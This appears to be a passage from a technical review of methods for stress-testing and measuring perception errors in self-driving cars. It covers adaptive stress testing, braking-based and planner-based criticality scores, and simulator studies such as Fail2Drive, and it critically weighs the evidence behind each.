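Likelihood matters because almost any car will crash if the disturbances are strange enough. If the sensors place a pedestrian 50 metres from where she is, the car may well hit her, but a developer learns little from that crash. Koren and colleagues used a reward that penalises unlikely disturbances. They simulated a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph in three scenarios, with one or two pedestrians. In two of them, a pedestrian had to veer towards the car to get hit, and the best sequences had total penalties of 62 and 52. The crash in the other scenario was by far the most likely, with a penalty of only 1.7, and was the only one that the researchers blamed on the car. The pedestrian walked across almost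 normally, and the car hit her because it ignored pedestrians until they were in the road.

The researchers compared two ways of learning. Tree search keeps a branching record of the disturbances it has tried and explores the promising branches further. The other method trains a neural network to choose disturbances. They report that the network needed less than 1% as many simulation steps as tree search, but not all their results show this. In the scenario where the car was to blame, the network used 800,000 steps, which is 43% of the 1.85 million for tree search. They also multiplied the average for one tree search by 100 to allow for repeated runs.

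### Simulated rain on lidar

Delecki and colleagues used adaptive stress testing to find the tracking and prediction errors in simulated rain described earlier. For each of the 123 nuScenes scenes, tree search had up to 2,000 attempts to find a sequence of rain disturbances that caused a serious error. Random search had the same number of attempts. The table shows the share of scenes in which each method succeeded:

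| Rain and type of error | Random search | Adaptive stress testing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 15 mm an hour, tracking or prediction | 22.1% | 31.7% |
| 20 to 40 mm an hour, tracking or prediction | 25.1% | 51.2% |
| 5 to 15 mm an hour, prediction only | 21.9% | 29.3% |

In heavy rain, adaptive stress testing found errors in about 63 scenes and random search in 31, a difference too large to be chance. In light rain the figures were about 39 and 27, and chance could explain much of that difference. Adaptive stress testing also ran for 90 minutes per scene and random search for 60, so random search might have found a few more errors with equal time.

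The researchers also tried an older method that removes the lidar points a detector relies on most. It found errors in 69.1% of scenes, more than either of the other methods, but it removed many more points from each vehicle than rain would. It also took 200 minutes per scene. It found no prediction errors because it made vehicles disappear before the software could predict their paths.

In one scene, the rain made a car in the next lane appear to turn into the self-driving car's path when it was driving straight. A self-driving car might brake hard for no reason in response, but these were open-loop tests, in which the system's output doesn't control a car, so they couldn't show whether it would brake.

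The experiment is evidence that a search can find errors that build up over several moments. Because it tested lidar rather than cameras, it is not evidence that rain would mislead image recognition in the same way.

### A commercial truck

Warner and colleagues ran adaptive stress testing on the truck that had not crashed in 2,000 random runs. After 1,000 training runs, the learned disturbances caused a crash in 94.6% of 300 further runs. Training and testing took about 14 hours, compared with 26 hours for the random runs. Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company, supported the work and employs three of the researchers.

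The 94.6% measures how well the program learned to cause crashes, and the truck would crash far less often in use. The position errors that caused these crashes were extremely unlikely, even under the researchers' own error model. Although the program was rewarded for choosing likely disturbances, it had added errors to the right that weren't necessary to cause the crash.

The researchers tried a second method, introduced in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024). It is meant to reproduce the whole range of likely failures instead of finding one. A diffusion model generates sequences of disturbances instead of pictures. The software ranks the sequences by how close they bring the car to failure, retrains the model on the most dangerous ones, and repeats. For the truck, it kept the most dangerous 30% each time.

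This method caused only nine crashes in its 300 final runs, but the errors behind them were about as likely as those in ordinary random runs. Each crash cost 52 cents in computing, compared with 2 cents for adaptive stress testing. A developer who wants to know what could plausibly go wrong would learn more from the nine crashes.

Learned searches don't always beat random ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) repeated an earlier study in which reinforcement learning had done better than random testing. It did not confirm the advantage, though a redesigned learning program did beat random testing. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), dense random sampling found most of the failing runs when a simplified model replaced the camera and the recognition software. Random sampling may be enough when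 each run takes little computation.

### Crashes that no car could avoid

A search that is rewarded for crashes may learn to drive other vehicles into the car being tested. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, collected counts of how often this happens. Other vehicles were to blame for 151 of 192 crashes found by the tool AV-Fuzzer and 10 of 31 found by DriveFuzz. They were to blame for all 1,109 crashes found by a method that gave them random starting positions and constant speeds. Because the share varies so much, a crash count means little until somebody has checked who caused the crashes.

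One remedy is to change the reward. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) rewarded only crashes in which the car had behaved improperly for more than a set share of the time. They took their definition of improper behaviour from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules based on minimum distances. With the values they chose, a car at 25 mph needs about 9 metres to stop for a pedestrian in its path. If the pedestrian is closer than that and the car isn't braking hard, the car is behaving improperly.

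Under the ordinary reward, most of the crashes were not the car's fault. Under the new one, the car had behaved improperly at some point in every crash, and for more than a quarter of the run in most of them. This is partly because the new reward is given only for such crashes. Better evidence for the new reward is a case the search found in which sensor errors made the car drive straight into a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

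These rules can also make the search discard crashes that the car could have avoided. Suppose a car passes a row of parked cars at 50 km/h and brakes as hard as it can the moment a child steps out 10 metres ahead. The search would discard the crash because the car obeyed the rules on distance, even though a slower car could have stopped.

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) applies similar rules to each crash on a simulated highway. It discards a crash if the other vehicle cut in or braked too close to the car being tested, or accelerated into it from behind. When both vehicles are travelling at 90 km/h, the formula requires a gap of only 10 metres, which the car covers in 0.4 seconds. The formula assumes that the car reacts within 0.2 seconds, which is fair in the simulator because the driving software receives every vehicle's exact position and speed. A real car that needs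 several camera images to start tracking another vehicle might react too late, and the crash would count as valid even though no such car could have avoided it.

Even a search that finds likely failures will turn up some unavoidable ones. To avoid four of its nine crashes, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planning software.

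### Many copies of one failure

Once a learning program has found one way to cause a crash, it has little reason to look for another. Corso, Du and colleagues asked for 25 failures in a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians, and got the same kind 25 times: a pedestrian moving too close to a car that had already stopped. They then added a bonus for failures in which the vehicles and pedestrians followed different paths from those in earlier failures:

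| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | Bonus for different failures |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| One car comes too close to the other | 0 | 6 |

The bonus exposed two real weaknesses, but 15 of the 25 failures were still of the original, unhelpful kind. Combining the bonus with the reward for improper driving might have removed those 15, but the researchers did not try it.

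Humeniuk and colleagues vary the starting conditions. A learning program first finds manoeuvres by another vehicle that cause valid crashes. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most successful candidates, then replays those manoeuvres from different positions, lanes and speeds. With the same number of tests, the two together found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the learning program alone.

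Many failures can be of the same kind, so the researchers also group them. They first remove near-duplicates by comparing the vehicles' relative positions and speeds over the last eight time steps before each crash. They then turn each remaining crash into a list of events, such as "cuts in, brakes, collision", and group crashes whose lists differ by only a few changes. For each of the two driving programs they tested, about 200 failures fell into about 12 patterns. In one pattern, the car failed to brake when the vehicle ahead slowed down. A developer can investigate 12 patterns much more easily than 200 crashes. However, none of these patterns is a recognition failure, because the simulator has no cameras.

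Warner and colleagues instead looked for patterns in the position errors that caused the truck's crashes. They reduced 300 crashes from adaptive stress testing to three typical sequences of errors. When they replayed each sequence in the same scenario and in similar ones, it caused crashes again. Errors in the other vehicle's perceived distance ahead mattered more than errors in its sideways position. A developer could use that result to decide which measurements to improve first.

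### What the search assumes about errors

"Most likely" means most likely according to a model that the tester has chosen. Koren and colleagues assumed that a pedestrian keeps walking in the same direction on average. They acknowledge that real pedestrians respond to where they are and what the vehicle is doing. A different assumption could change which crash is most likely.

Warner and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, the errors of the truck's sensors. The assumed errors grow with distance, with a typical size of 2 metres along the road for a vehicle 50 metres ahead, and they treated this as the worst performance a safety specification would allow. If the real sensors are more accurate, they argue, the truck should be at least as safe as the simulation suggests. This is a sensible way to test against a specification, but it covers only errors in position, not cases where a detector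 misses a vehicle completely.

Persistent errors are a more serious problem for recognition. When adaptive stress testing calculates how likely a sequence of disturbances is, it usually treats each one as independent of the one before. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in one picture out of ten. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is one in 10 billion, and the search will treat that as practically impossible. But if the detector misses her because she is wearing black on an unlit street, it may miss her in every picture. In the IIHS tests, the Honda and the Mazda never slowed for a dummy with reflective strips, which looks much more like a persistent failure than a series of independent misses.

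Measuring errors separately for each environmental condition would help. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a table of a network's error rates for each condition, then combines it with a model of the car's controls to calculate how the whole system behaves. These error rates are also closer to a real classifier's than those of Dreossi and colleagues' perfect and always-wrong classifiers. The tables' accuracy depends on the pictures used to build them, and few datasets contain many children at night or wheelchair users.

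Testers may also miss failures if they assume that the strongest disturbance is the most dangerous. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) describes a camera-based steering model that drove without trouble in simulated fog and darkness when the disturbance stayed at one strength throughout each drive. But when the strength could vary from point to point along the road, a mathematical analysis could not rule out steering errors beyond the permitted limit. Real fog is patchy, though it is unlikely to have the most harmful strength at every point.

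Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested eight openly available whole driving systems to see whether passing a hard test meant passing easier versions of it, and whether a car that completed a manoeuvre could also complete it from a point partway through. Most failed to meet these conditions. For such a system, finding no failures in the hardest cases is weak evidence that the car can handle milder ones.

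## How is the danger of a recognition error measured?

Testers measure the danger of a recognition error by estimating how hard the car would have to brake or steer because of it, how little time the car would have to react, or how much the error would change its planned path. By one such measure, 65% to 93% of errors on two large driving datasets fell below the level researchers had chosen as critical. These scores help testers choose which errors to investigate, but the evidence that they predict collisions comes from a few simulator experiments. In one of those, ordinary average precision predicted collisions almost as well as the best safety score.

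Average precision is a poor guide to the danger of any single error because it counts all misses equally. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, note that missing a parked car far in the distance lowers a detector's score as much as missing a car that brakes hard just in front. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives an example from the KITTI dataset. A detector found five of the nine objects in a street scene, a miss rate of 44%, and reported nothing that wasn't there. One of the objects it missed was a cyclist whom the car might hit. The proposed safety score for the scene is 0, because such a collision would probably be fatal. If the detector had found the cyclist and missed one more parked car, its miss rate would still have been 44%.

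### How hard the car would have to brake

The simplest way to tell these misses apart is to calculate the braking they would demand. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, do this with a standard formula from mechanics. For a stationary object in the car's path, the required deceleration is

*a* = *v*² / (2(*R* − *vt*))

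Here *v* is the car's speed, *R* is the distance at which the detector finds the object, and *t* is the time the car takes to react. The car covers *vt* before the brakes start to work, which leaves *R* − *vt* for stopping. Kaul and colleagues assume a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a limit of 10 m/s², about the most that tyres can manage on a dry road. At 50 km/h, the car travels 4.2 metres before it starts to slow:

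| Distance when found | Deceleration needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 2.7 m/s² | Moderate braking |
| 20 m | 6.1 m/s² | Emergency braking |
| 13 m | 10.9 m/s² | The car cannot stop in time |

The braking limit of 10 m/s² is generous. The earlier examples, in which a car at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to brake, assume roughly 7 m/s². At 7 m/s² the car has to detect the object by the time it is 18 metres away, compared with 14 metres at 10 m/s².

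If the object is moving in the same direction as the car, the formula uses the difference between their speeds. A car at 50 km/h that detects another vehicle 13 metres ahead must brake at 10.9 m/s² if that vehicle is stationary, but only at 1.4 m/s² if it is moving at 30 km/h. A miss rate counts these two late detections equally.

### Ten misses in a row

A detector that misses an object in one picture usually has another chance to find it a fraction of a second later. At ten pictures a second, ten misses in a row take one second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. An object that could have been detected at 27 metres, where the car would have had to brake at 4.2 m/s² to stop in time, is then 13 metres away.

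A detector is far more likely to miss an object many times in a row when the misses share a cause, as with the pedestrian in black on an unlit street. Suppose a detector misses an object in half of all pictures. If each miss is independent, the chance of ten in a row is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If a miss is followed by another 90% of the time, the chance is 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or about 19%, which is about 200 times as high with the same overall miss rate.

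Whether errors are independent depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021) discusses a car that waits to turn left and repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle. If rain causes the errors, treating each one as independent may be reasonable, since the drops are in different places every time. If the other vehicle's reflective surface causes them, they will continue as long as that vehicle is in view.

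Kaul and colleagues found an example of persistent misses in Argoverse 2, a driving dataset labelled ten times a second. BEVFusion, a detector that combines camera and lidar, missed a car almost directly ahead for about 16 seconds, or some 160 pictures in a row. If misses were independent, even a detector that missed nine pictures out of ten would miss 160 in a row only about once in 20 million tries.

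The tracking software described earlier can bridge a short gap in detection but not a long one. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. The length of the longest gap can therefore matter more than the overall miss rate, as Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) found in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* when they added artificial misses to simulated driving.

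### Time to collision

Time to collision, the oldest and most familiar criticality metric, is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. For a car travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary object 20 metres ahead, it is 1.4 seconds. Kaul and colleagues classify times between one and two seconds as critical and times under one second as imminent.

Equal times can demand very different braking. For a stationary object, the braking formula can be rewritten as

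*a* = *v* / (2(*TTC* − *t*))

where *TTC* is the time to collision. With two seconds left, a car at 50 km/h needs 4.1 m/s² and a car at 100 km/h needs 8.2 m/s². The metric also assumes that both speeds stay constant. If a car follows another at the same speed, 5 metres behind, they will never collide on this assumption, although the car would be in serious trouble if its detector missed the vehicle ahead and that vehicle braked.

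Time to collision also means something different for false positives, or phantoms. If the detector misses a real car one second away, people may get hurt, whereas a phantom one second away may make the self-driving car brake hard for nothing, which mainly endangers whoever is following.

### Zones in which an object can matter

Another approach ignores errors about objects that the car could not hit. The simplest version draws a fixed area in front of the car and counts only the misses inside it. A more careful version calculates the area each vehicle could reach within the next few seconds and counts an error only if the two areas overlap.

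Kaul and colleagues use this second version, in which the areas grow quickly. They allow each vehicle to accelerate sideways at up to 2 m/s², so after three seconds its area extends 9.9 metres to either side, which is wider than many streets. The calculation also ignores lanes, kerbs and traffic rules. As a result, it kept 98% of the missed objects in nuScenes, and about 90% of the missed cars that later scored as critical were outside the self-driving car's path. Half of those were more than 20 metres to one side.

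They also tried a strict filter, which assumes that both vehicles keep moving as they are and checks whether their outlines would touch. It kept only 2% of the missed objects, cutting the number of critical misses of cars and trucks across three detection systems from 2,946 to 47. The strict filter can discard real dangers, such as an oncoming driver who is about to turn across the road, so the right number is probably between the two. A count of "critical" errors is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester explains how the filter works.

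### Scores based on a planner

Philion and colleagues let planning software decide which errors matter. They trained a neural network on 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths from nuScenes. Given a map and the boxes around nearby objects, the network divides the area around the car into squares 30 centimetres wide and estimates how likely the car is to be in each one at moments over the next four seconds or so. They run it once with the true boxes and once with the detector's boxes, then measure how much the two forecasts differ:

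difference = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*))

*P*(*x*) is the probability of square *x* given the true boxes, and *Q*(*x*) is its probability given the detector's boxes. The sum covers all squares. Adding up the results for all the moments gives the score, called planning KL-divergence (PKL). A perfect detector scores 0.

A simplified example has two outcomes instead of thousands of squares. On a clear road, the planner gives a 90% chance that the car drives on and a 10% chance that it stops. A phantom directly ahead reverses those numbers, a difference of 1.76. A phantom in a nearby car park changes them only to 88% and 12%, a difference of 0.002. Average precision penalises the two phantoms about equally.

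As one would hope, PKL generally gives more weight to missed vehicles that are close or moving fast. The nuScenes detection score, a common extension of average precision, by contrast hardly changes with a missed vehicle's distance or speed. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) reports that one detector had an average PKL of 0.13 when the car was standing still and 1.35 when it was moving slowly, though the detector's average precision was almost the same in both cases.

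Philion and colleagues also asked people which of two sets of errors in the same scene was more dangerous. In 79% of 730 responses, people agreed with PKL rather than the nuScenes score. The researchers had chosen the 75 scenes because the two scores disagreed on them, and the comments suggest that some people misunderstood the task. More importantly, the survey measured people's opinions about danger, not whether the errors led to collisions.

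PKL measures a change of plan, which is not quite the same as danger. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) describes phantom objects near the car that greatly changed how the planner rated its options but left its behaviour almost unchanged, so PKL was close to zero. A slightly different planner might have braked. PKL's planner also isn't given the car's route, so it can't determine whether the car is about to turn left or right at an intersection. The score therefore depends on the planner as well as the detector, and a developer would learn more by using the planner from the actual car.

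### Effort scores for missed and phantom objects

Kaul and colleagues avoid the need for a planner by scoring errors in physical units. They treat missed objects and phantoms differently:

- For a missed object, the score is the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment during the miss, in m/s². They call this the maximum deceleration rate.
- For a phantom, the score is the average braking it would call for multiplied by how long it lasts, in m/s. They call this false speed reduction.

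They also score steering by the sideways acceleration needed to get past the object. To move a distance *d* sideways in time *T*, a car needs 2*d*/*T*², so moving one metre takes 2 m/s² with one second left and 0.5 m/s² with two. In one scene, a detector missed the vehicle ahead for 19 seconds. The braking score reached the limit of 10 m/s², but the steering score was about 0.5 m/s², so a gentle lane change would have been enough if the next lane was free.

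A miss counts as critical from 4 m/s² and a phantom from 2.5 m/s. The researchers applied the scores to three detection systems on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, and 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds. These are the results for cars in nuScenes, with each error counted once however long it lasted:

| System | Missed cars | Share critical | Phantom cars | Share critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
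| AB3DMOT (lidar) | 3,252 | 21% | 36,239 | 13% |
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 3,554 | 21% | 40,172 | 9% |
| BEVFusion (camera and lidar) | 3,865 | 24% | 3,440 | 13% |

There are so many phantoms partly because the researchers kept every box with a confidence of at least 0.1. BEVFusion had far fewer phantoms but missed more cars. We can't tell from the scores which is better, because nobody has established how much unnecessary braking is as bad as one dangerous miss. Rankings also changed between datasets. AB3DMOT's phantoms required more total braking than CenterPoint's on nuScenes, but less than half as much on Argoverse 2.

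The main finding, that most errors require little response from the car, is probably right. The broad filter includes so many objects beside the road that the true share of harmless errors may well be higher. But the exact percentages depend on thresholds the researchers chose and on their rule that a box more than 2 metres from the true position counts as a miss. A planner might still work well with a box that is 2.1 metres off.

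The phantom score is harder to interpret than its unit suggests. One phantom that called for gentle braking of 1.46 m/s² over 12 seconds scored 17.5 m/s. Another that called for 6.4 m/s² over 1.5 seconds scored 9.5 m/s, though it would probably put a driver following close behind in more danger. The highest score was 200 m/s, or 720 km/h, which is more speed than any car could lose by braking. Such scores are possible because the recorded car never reacted to the phantom, so its speed stayed the same and the braking called for kept adding to the score.

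Recordings can also make a miss look safer than it was. The car that BEVFusion missed for 16 seconds scored only 2.4 m/s², well below critical, because the recorded car slowed and stopped behind it. Its driver presumably saw the car ahead. If the recorded car had relied on BEVFusion alone, it might not have slowed, and the demand would have kept rising. Kaul and colleagues warn that their scores are for finding errors to investigate and do not replace closed-loop tests.

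### Do the scores predict collisions?

To find out whether a score predicts collisions, researchers test several detectors in the same simulated car, count the collisions that occur with each detector in use, and compare the counts with the scores. They express the result as a correlation, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested 16 lidar detectors this way in the CARLA simulator, on 36 routes of about 1.5 km with dense traffic. These are the correlations with the number of collisions:

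| Score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Average precision, with nearby objects weighted more | 0.955 |
| nuScenes detection score | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.770 |
| Change in the last point of the planned path | 0.653 |

Average precision did very well, and the two planner-based scores, which are simpler than PKL, did worst. This is evidence against dismissing average precision as irrelevant to safety. With 16 detectors, a measured correlation of 0.903 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.74 to 0.97, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

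The result is compatible with the example of the distant parked car. The 16 detectors were eight designs, each tested halfway through training and again at the end, so some were probably much better than others. A detector that misses more cars overall will also miss more of the cars directly ahead. Average precision can therefore separate good detectors from bad ones, but it doesn't show which of a detector's errors are dangerous, and it may be less useful for choosing between two detectors of similar quality.

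A second experiment was less favourable to average precision. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that its correlation with collision rate was 0.699, compared with 0.925 for their own safety score. Their score measures whether the detected box covers the whole object as seen from the car, and whether it is no farther away than the real object. A box twice as large as a pedestrian that covers her completely has an overlap of only 50% by the usual measure, but it gets full marks for coverage. This suits collision avoidance because a car that detects an obstacle as slightly too big or too close will stop early.

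The figures come from an experiment in Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, which covered 12 related camera detectors in a single parking scenario with a crossing pedestrian. With so few detectors, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, although the measured value was 0.699. One scenario is also a narrow basis for a general claim, particularly when the people who designed the score chose the test.

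Stronger evidence would come from changing a detector to improve its safety score and checking whether collisions fall. In 2026, Liao and colleagues changed the training of SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving model that still detects objects, to give more weight to the side of each object nearest the car. The share of its planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs, even though its ordinary detection score fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5. That fits the idea that some errors matter more than others. But this was an open-loop test on nuScenes recordings, and the difference is about three collisions in 10,000 planned paths.

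Testers often judge an end-to-end model by comparing its steering or planned path with what a human driver did in a recording. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested 82 versions of such a model in CARLA. One established score, which counts only large errors, correlated at 0.22 with the quality of closed-loop driving, and the best existing score reached about 0.61. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so a model can match the human driver almost all the time and still fail in the few seconds that matter. The researchers raised the correlation to 0.69 by giving more weight to moments when the model was uncertain. They measured uncertainty by how much the model's answers varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network.

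Even if the correlation is high, a developer can use it only to judge which of two detectors would probably lead to fewer crashes in the same car. It doesn't establish what score is safe enough, or what would happen with a different planner.

### From a miss rate to a risk

Risk also depends on where an error happens. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a car that moves between fast and slow driving, and between intersections and the roads connecting them. In each situation, hazards that require braking appear at rates taken from recordings of human drivers. The researchers gave the car a 1 in 1,000 chance of overlooking a hazard in one situation at a time.

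Above 54 km/h, misses between intersections caused more accidents than misses at intersections, and at lower speeds the reverse was true. This is probably because of how often hazards occur in each place. In the recordings, fast-moving cars began to brake 2,870 times between intersections and only twice while crossing one. When misses could happen anywhere, the chance of a serious accident over 9,100 hours of driving was about 0.1%. That figure is weak evidence about any real car, because the researchers had to assume several of the rates, including how often a late detection ends in a crash. The comparison between places is more useful, since it suggests where a better detector would help most.

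Safety engineers combine these factors by asking how often a dangerous situation arises (exposure), how likely the car or somebody else is to prevent a collision (avoidance), and how bad the injuries would be (severity). In simplified form:

risk = exposure × chance of a dangerous miss × chance that nothing prevents the collision × severity

Some hazards go away by themselves, for example when the vehicle ahead speeds up again. Others end in a collision at a reduced speed. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h starts braking at 10 m/s² 0.3 seconds after it detects a pedestrian. If it detects her at 13 metres, it hits her at about 15 km/h. If it detects her at 8 metres, it hits her at about 39 km/h, and her injuries are likely to be far worse.

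A difference in miss rates between groups of people reflects only one of these factors. In the largest comparison by age, detectors missed 44% of children and 24% of adults. Children were therefore 1.8 times as likely as adults to be missed, but the ratio of their risks of being hit could be very different.

If size is the only reason for the gap, a detector that finds an adult at 32 metres finds a child only at 20, the distances at which the two looked equally tall in the earlier example. At 50 km/h, the car must brake at 3.5 m/s² for the adult and 6.1 m/s² for the child, so it can stop for both and the gap causes no injuries. At 80 km/h, it must brake at 9.7 m/s² for the adult, which it can just do, but at 18.5 m/s² for the child, which is beyond its brakes, so it hits the child.

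Whether misses persist matters just as much. Suppose a collision takes ten misses in a row. If each miss is independent, a child is about 430 times as likely as an adult to be missed all ten times, though the chance is tiny for both (0.03% for the child). If a detector that misses someone once always keeps missing them, the chance is 44% for the child and 24% for the adult, a ratio of 1.8. The published miss rates come from separate still pictures, so we can't tell from them which case is closer to the truth.

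Other sensors could widen or narrow the gap between children and adults. If lidar also misses 1% of the adults and 3% of the children whom the camera misses, a child is 5.5 times as likely as an adult to go undetected. If it misses 1% of both, the ratio stays at 1.8, but each group's risk of going undetected falls a hundredfold.

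## Do recognition failures change how the whole car drives?

Recognition failures can make a simulated car crash, especially when the car loses track of something in its path for about half a second or more. But many recognition errors don't change how the car drives, and some driving models hit obstacles they have detected. Stop signs altered to mislead image recognition cause some of the best-known laboratory failures, but they caused no violations when researchers first tested them on a complete simulated driving system.

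### Adding errors to a simulated car

The most direct test is to give a simulated car false information about its surroundings and count the crashes. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) did this in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, using a single junction where the car had to cross a one-way street as five vehicles with right of way approached. The software looked for a gap in the traffic and adjusted the car's speed to arrive in the middle of it. The researchers altered the vehicle positions the software received, so their results don't depend on which sensor or detector caused the error.

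They ran 8,695 simulations without added errors and 9,661 with them. The table compares the odds of a collision, meaning the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without one.

| Added error | Odds of a collision, relative to no added error |
|---|---|
| One vehicle goes undetected | 5.20 |
| Everything in one part of the view goes undetected | 4.92 |
| Vehicles appear in the wrong direction | 2.52 |
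| A vehicle appears that isn't there | 2.23 |
| Information arrives late | 1.81 |
| All distances are wrong by the same proportion | 1.46 (could be chance) |

The researchers' figures imply that about 1.3% of runs without added errors ended in a collision, compared with about 6% of runs in the tests where a vehicle went undetected.

These averages understate the danger of a lasting error. In half of the test conditions, each run had a 1% to 50% chance of starting with an error that lasted throughout. About 18% of the runs in those conditions contained an error, and 4.8% of all the runs in them ended in a collision. If the error-free runs crashed at the usual rate, about one in five runs with a lasting error ended in a crash.

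A 0.29-second delay had no detectable effect, but a 0.58-second delay tripled the odds of a collision. Hiding or inventing the first vehicle in line multiplied the odds by six, while doing the same with the third cut them to a quarter. The same kind of error can therefore be dangerous or harmless, depending on which gap the car is aiming for.

Nascimento and colleagues also report that errors brought the car closer to other vehicles, but this result is hard to believe. Lasting errors supposedly reduced the average minimum distance by 1.73 metres, although only 18% of the runs contained one. Those runs would need a reduction of about 9.5 metres, more than the 8.62 metres the car kept without errors. The two sets of runs probably differed in some other way. The collision results look sounder because the effect grows with the probability of an error, from undetectable at 1% and 5% to 8.5 times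 the odds of a collision at 50%, but the exact ratios deserve some caution.

Briefly losing track of the vehicle ahead can also cause a collision. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, simulated a car with adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking. With normal perception, the car had no collisions when following another vehicle on a highway. When the vehicle ahead vanished from its data for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The software treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared. Braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and a car at 100 km/h travels 17 metres in that time.

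False positives were less harmful in these tests. A phantom obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs but caused no collisions. Sudden braking does, however, increase the risk of being hit from behind. Overestimating distances by 20% delayed braking by half a second.

The 27.3% figure applies to one simple set of braking rules. Tracking software that kept a vehicle in memory for a full second would bridge a gap of 0.4 seconds. The results without added errors are also inconsistent. The emergency brake was set to act when the time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds, and it acted in 6.1% of those runs, yet the lowest time to collision in any of them was 1.6 seconds.

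### Matched routes in Fail2Drive

In both of these experiments, the researchers chose the errors. Fail2Drive, released in April 2026, instead changes the street and lets each driving model make its own mistakes. Gerstenecker and colleagues built 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator, averaging 219 metres, each with one familiar route and one changed route. The changes were absent from the models' training and belong to 17 classes, which the researchers sort into four groups:

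- things the car should ignore, such as a construction site beside the road
- unfamiliar obstacles to steer around
- unfamiliar reasons to slow down or stop, such as an animal crossing
- situations that call for unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road

They tested seven learned driving models, running each one three times. The table shows the share of routes that each model completed successfully:

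| Model | Input | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |

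The average loss of 22.8% is relative to each model's score on the familiar routes. In absolute terms, success fell by 15 percentage points. Orion lost the least, but it had already failed almost half of the familiar routes.

A hand-written driving program with access to the simulator's true data succeeded on 97.0% of familiar routes and 95.3% of changed ones, so nearly all the changed routes are drivable. The researchers had extended the program to handle these situations, so its success doesn't show that hand-written rules cope better with surprises.

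Gerstenecker and colleagues examined the four best models (HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0) in more detail. They combined each model's success rate with its driving score, a measure of how far it got that includes penalties for collisions and traffic violations:

combined score = 2 × driving score × success rate / (driving score + success rate)

This score fell by an average of 53.6% when the car had to behave in an unfamiliar way, 33.6% when it had to steer around something unfamiliar, and only 7.2% when it had to slow down or stop for something unfamiliar. Most models therefore recognised many strange objects well enough to brake. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ tended to do better with animals that have human-like legs, such as deer and zebras, than with pigs or crocodiles.

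The hardest test was a wall across the road, which in four of the five cases carried a full-size picture of a road. The car had to stop and wait 60 seconds for the wall to disappear. All four models' combined scores fell from about 100 to 0. For SimLingo, the picture was clearly part of the problem, because it planned a path along the printed road and reported a vehicle in the photograph. But PlanT 2.0 doesn't use a camera, so the picture can't have caused its failure, and TransFuser++ hit the wall despite having lidar.

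### Obstacles that a car detects and still hits

PlanT 2.0 is the best evidence that recognition is only part of the problem. Its combined score fell from 86.4 to 64.8, a 25.0% loss, the largest of any model, even though the simulator gives it the true positions of objects. If faulty recognition were the only cause of failure, its score should have fallen little.

On roads completely blocked by trucks, vans or hay bales, PlanT's score fell by 69.5%. At construction sites, the score dropped from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign in place. PlanT had apparently learned to steer around cones rather than around whatever was in the way. Image classifiers learn the same kind of shortcut, but here it affects the choice of path.

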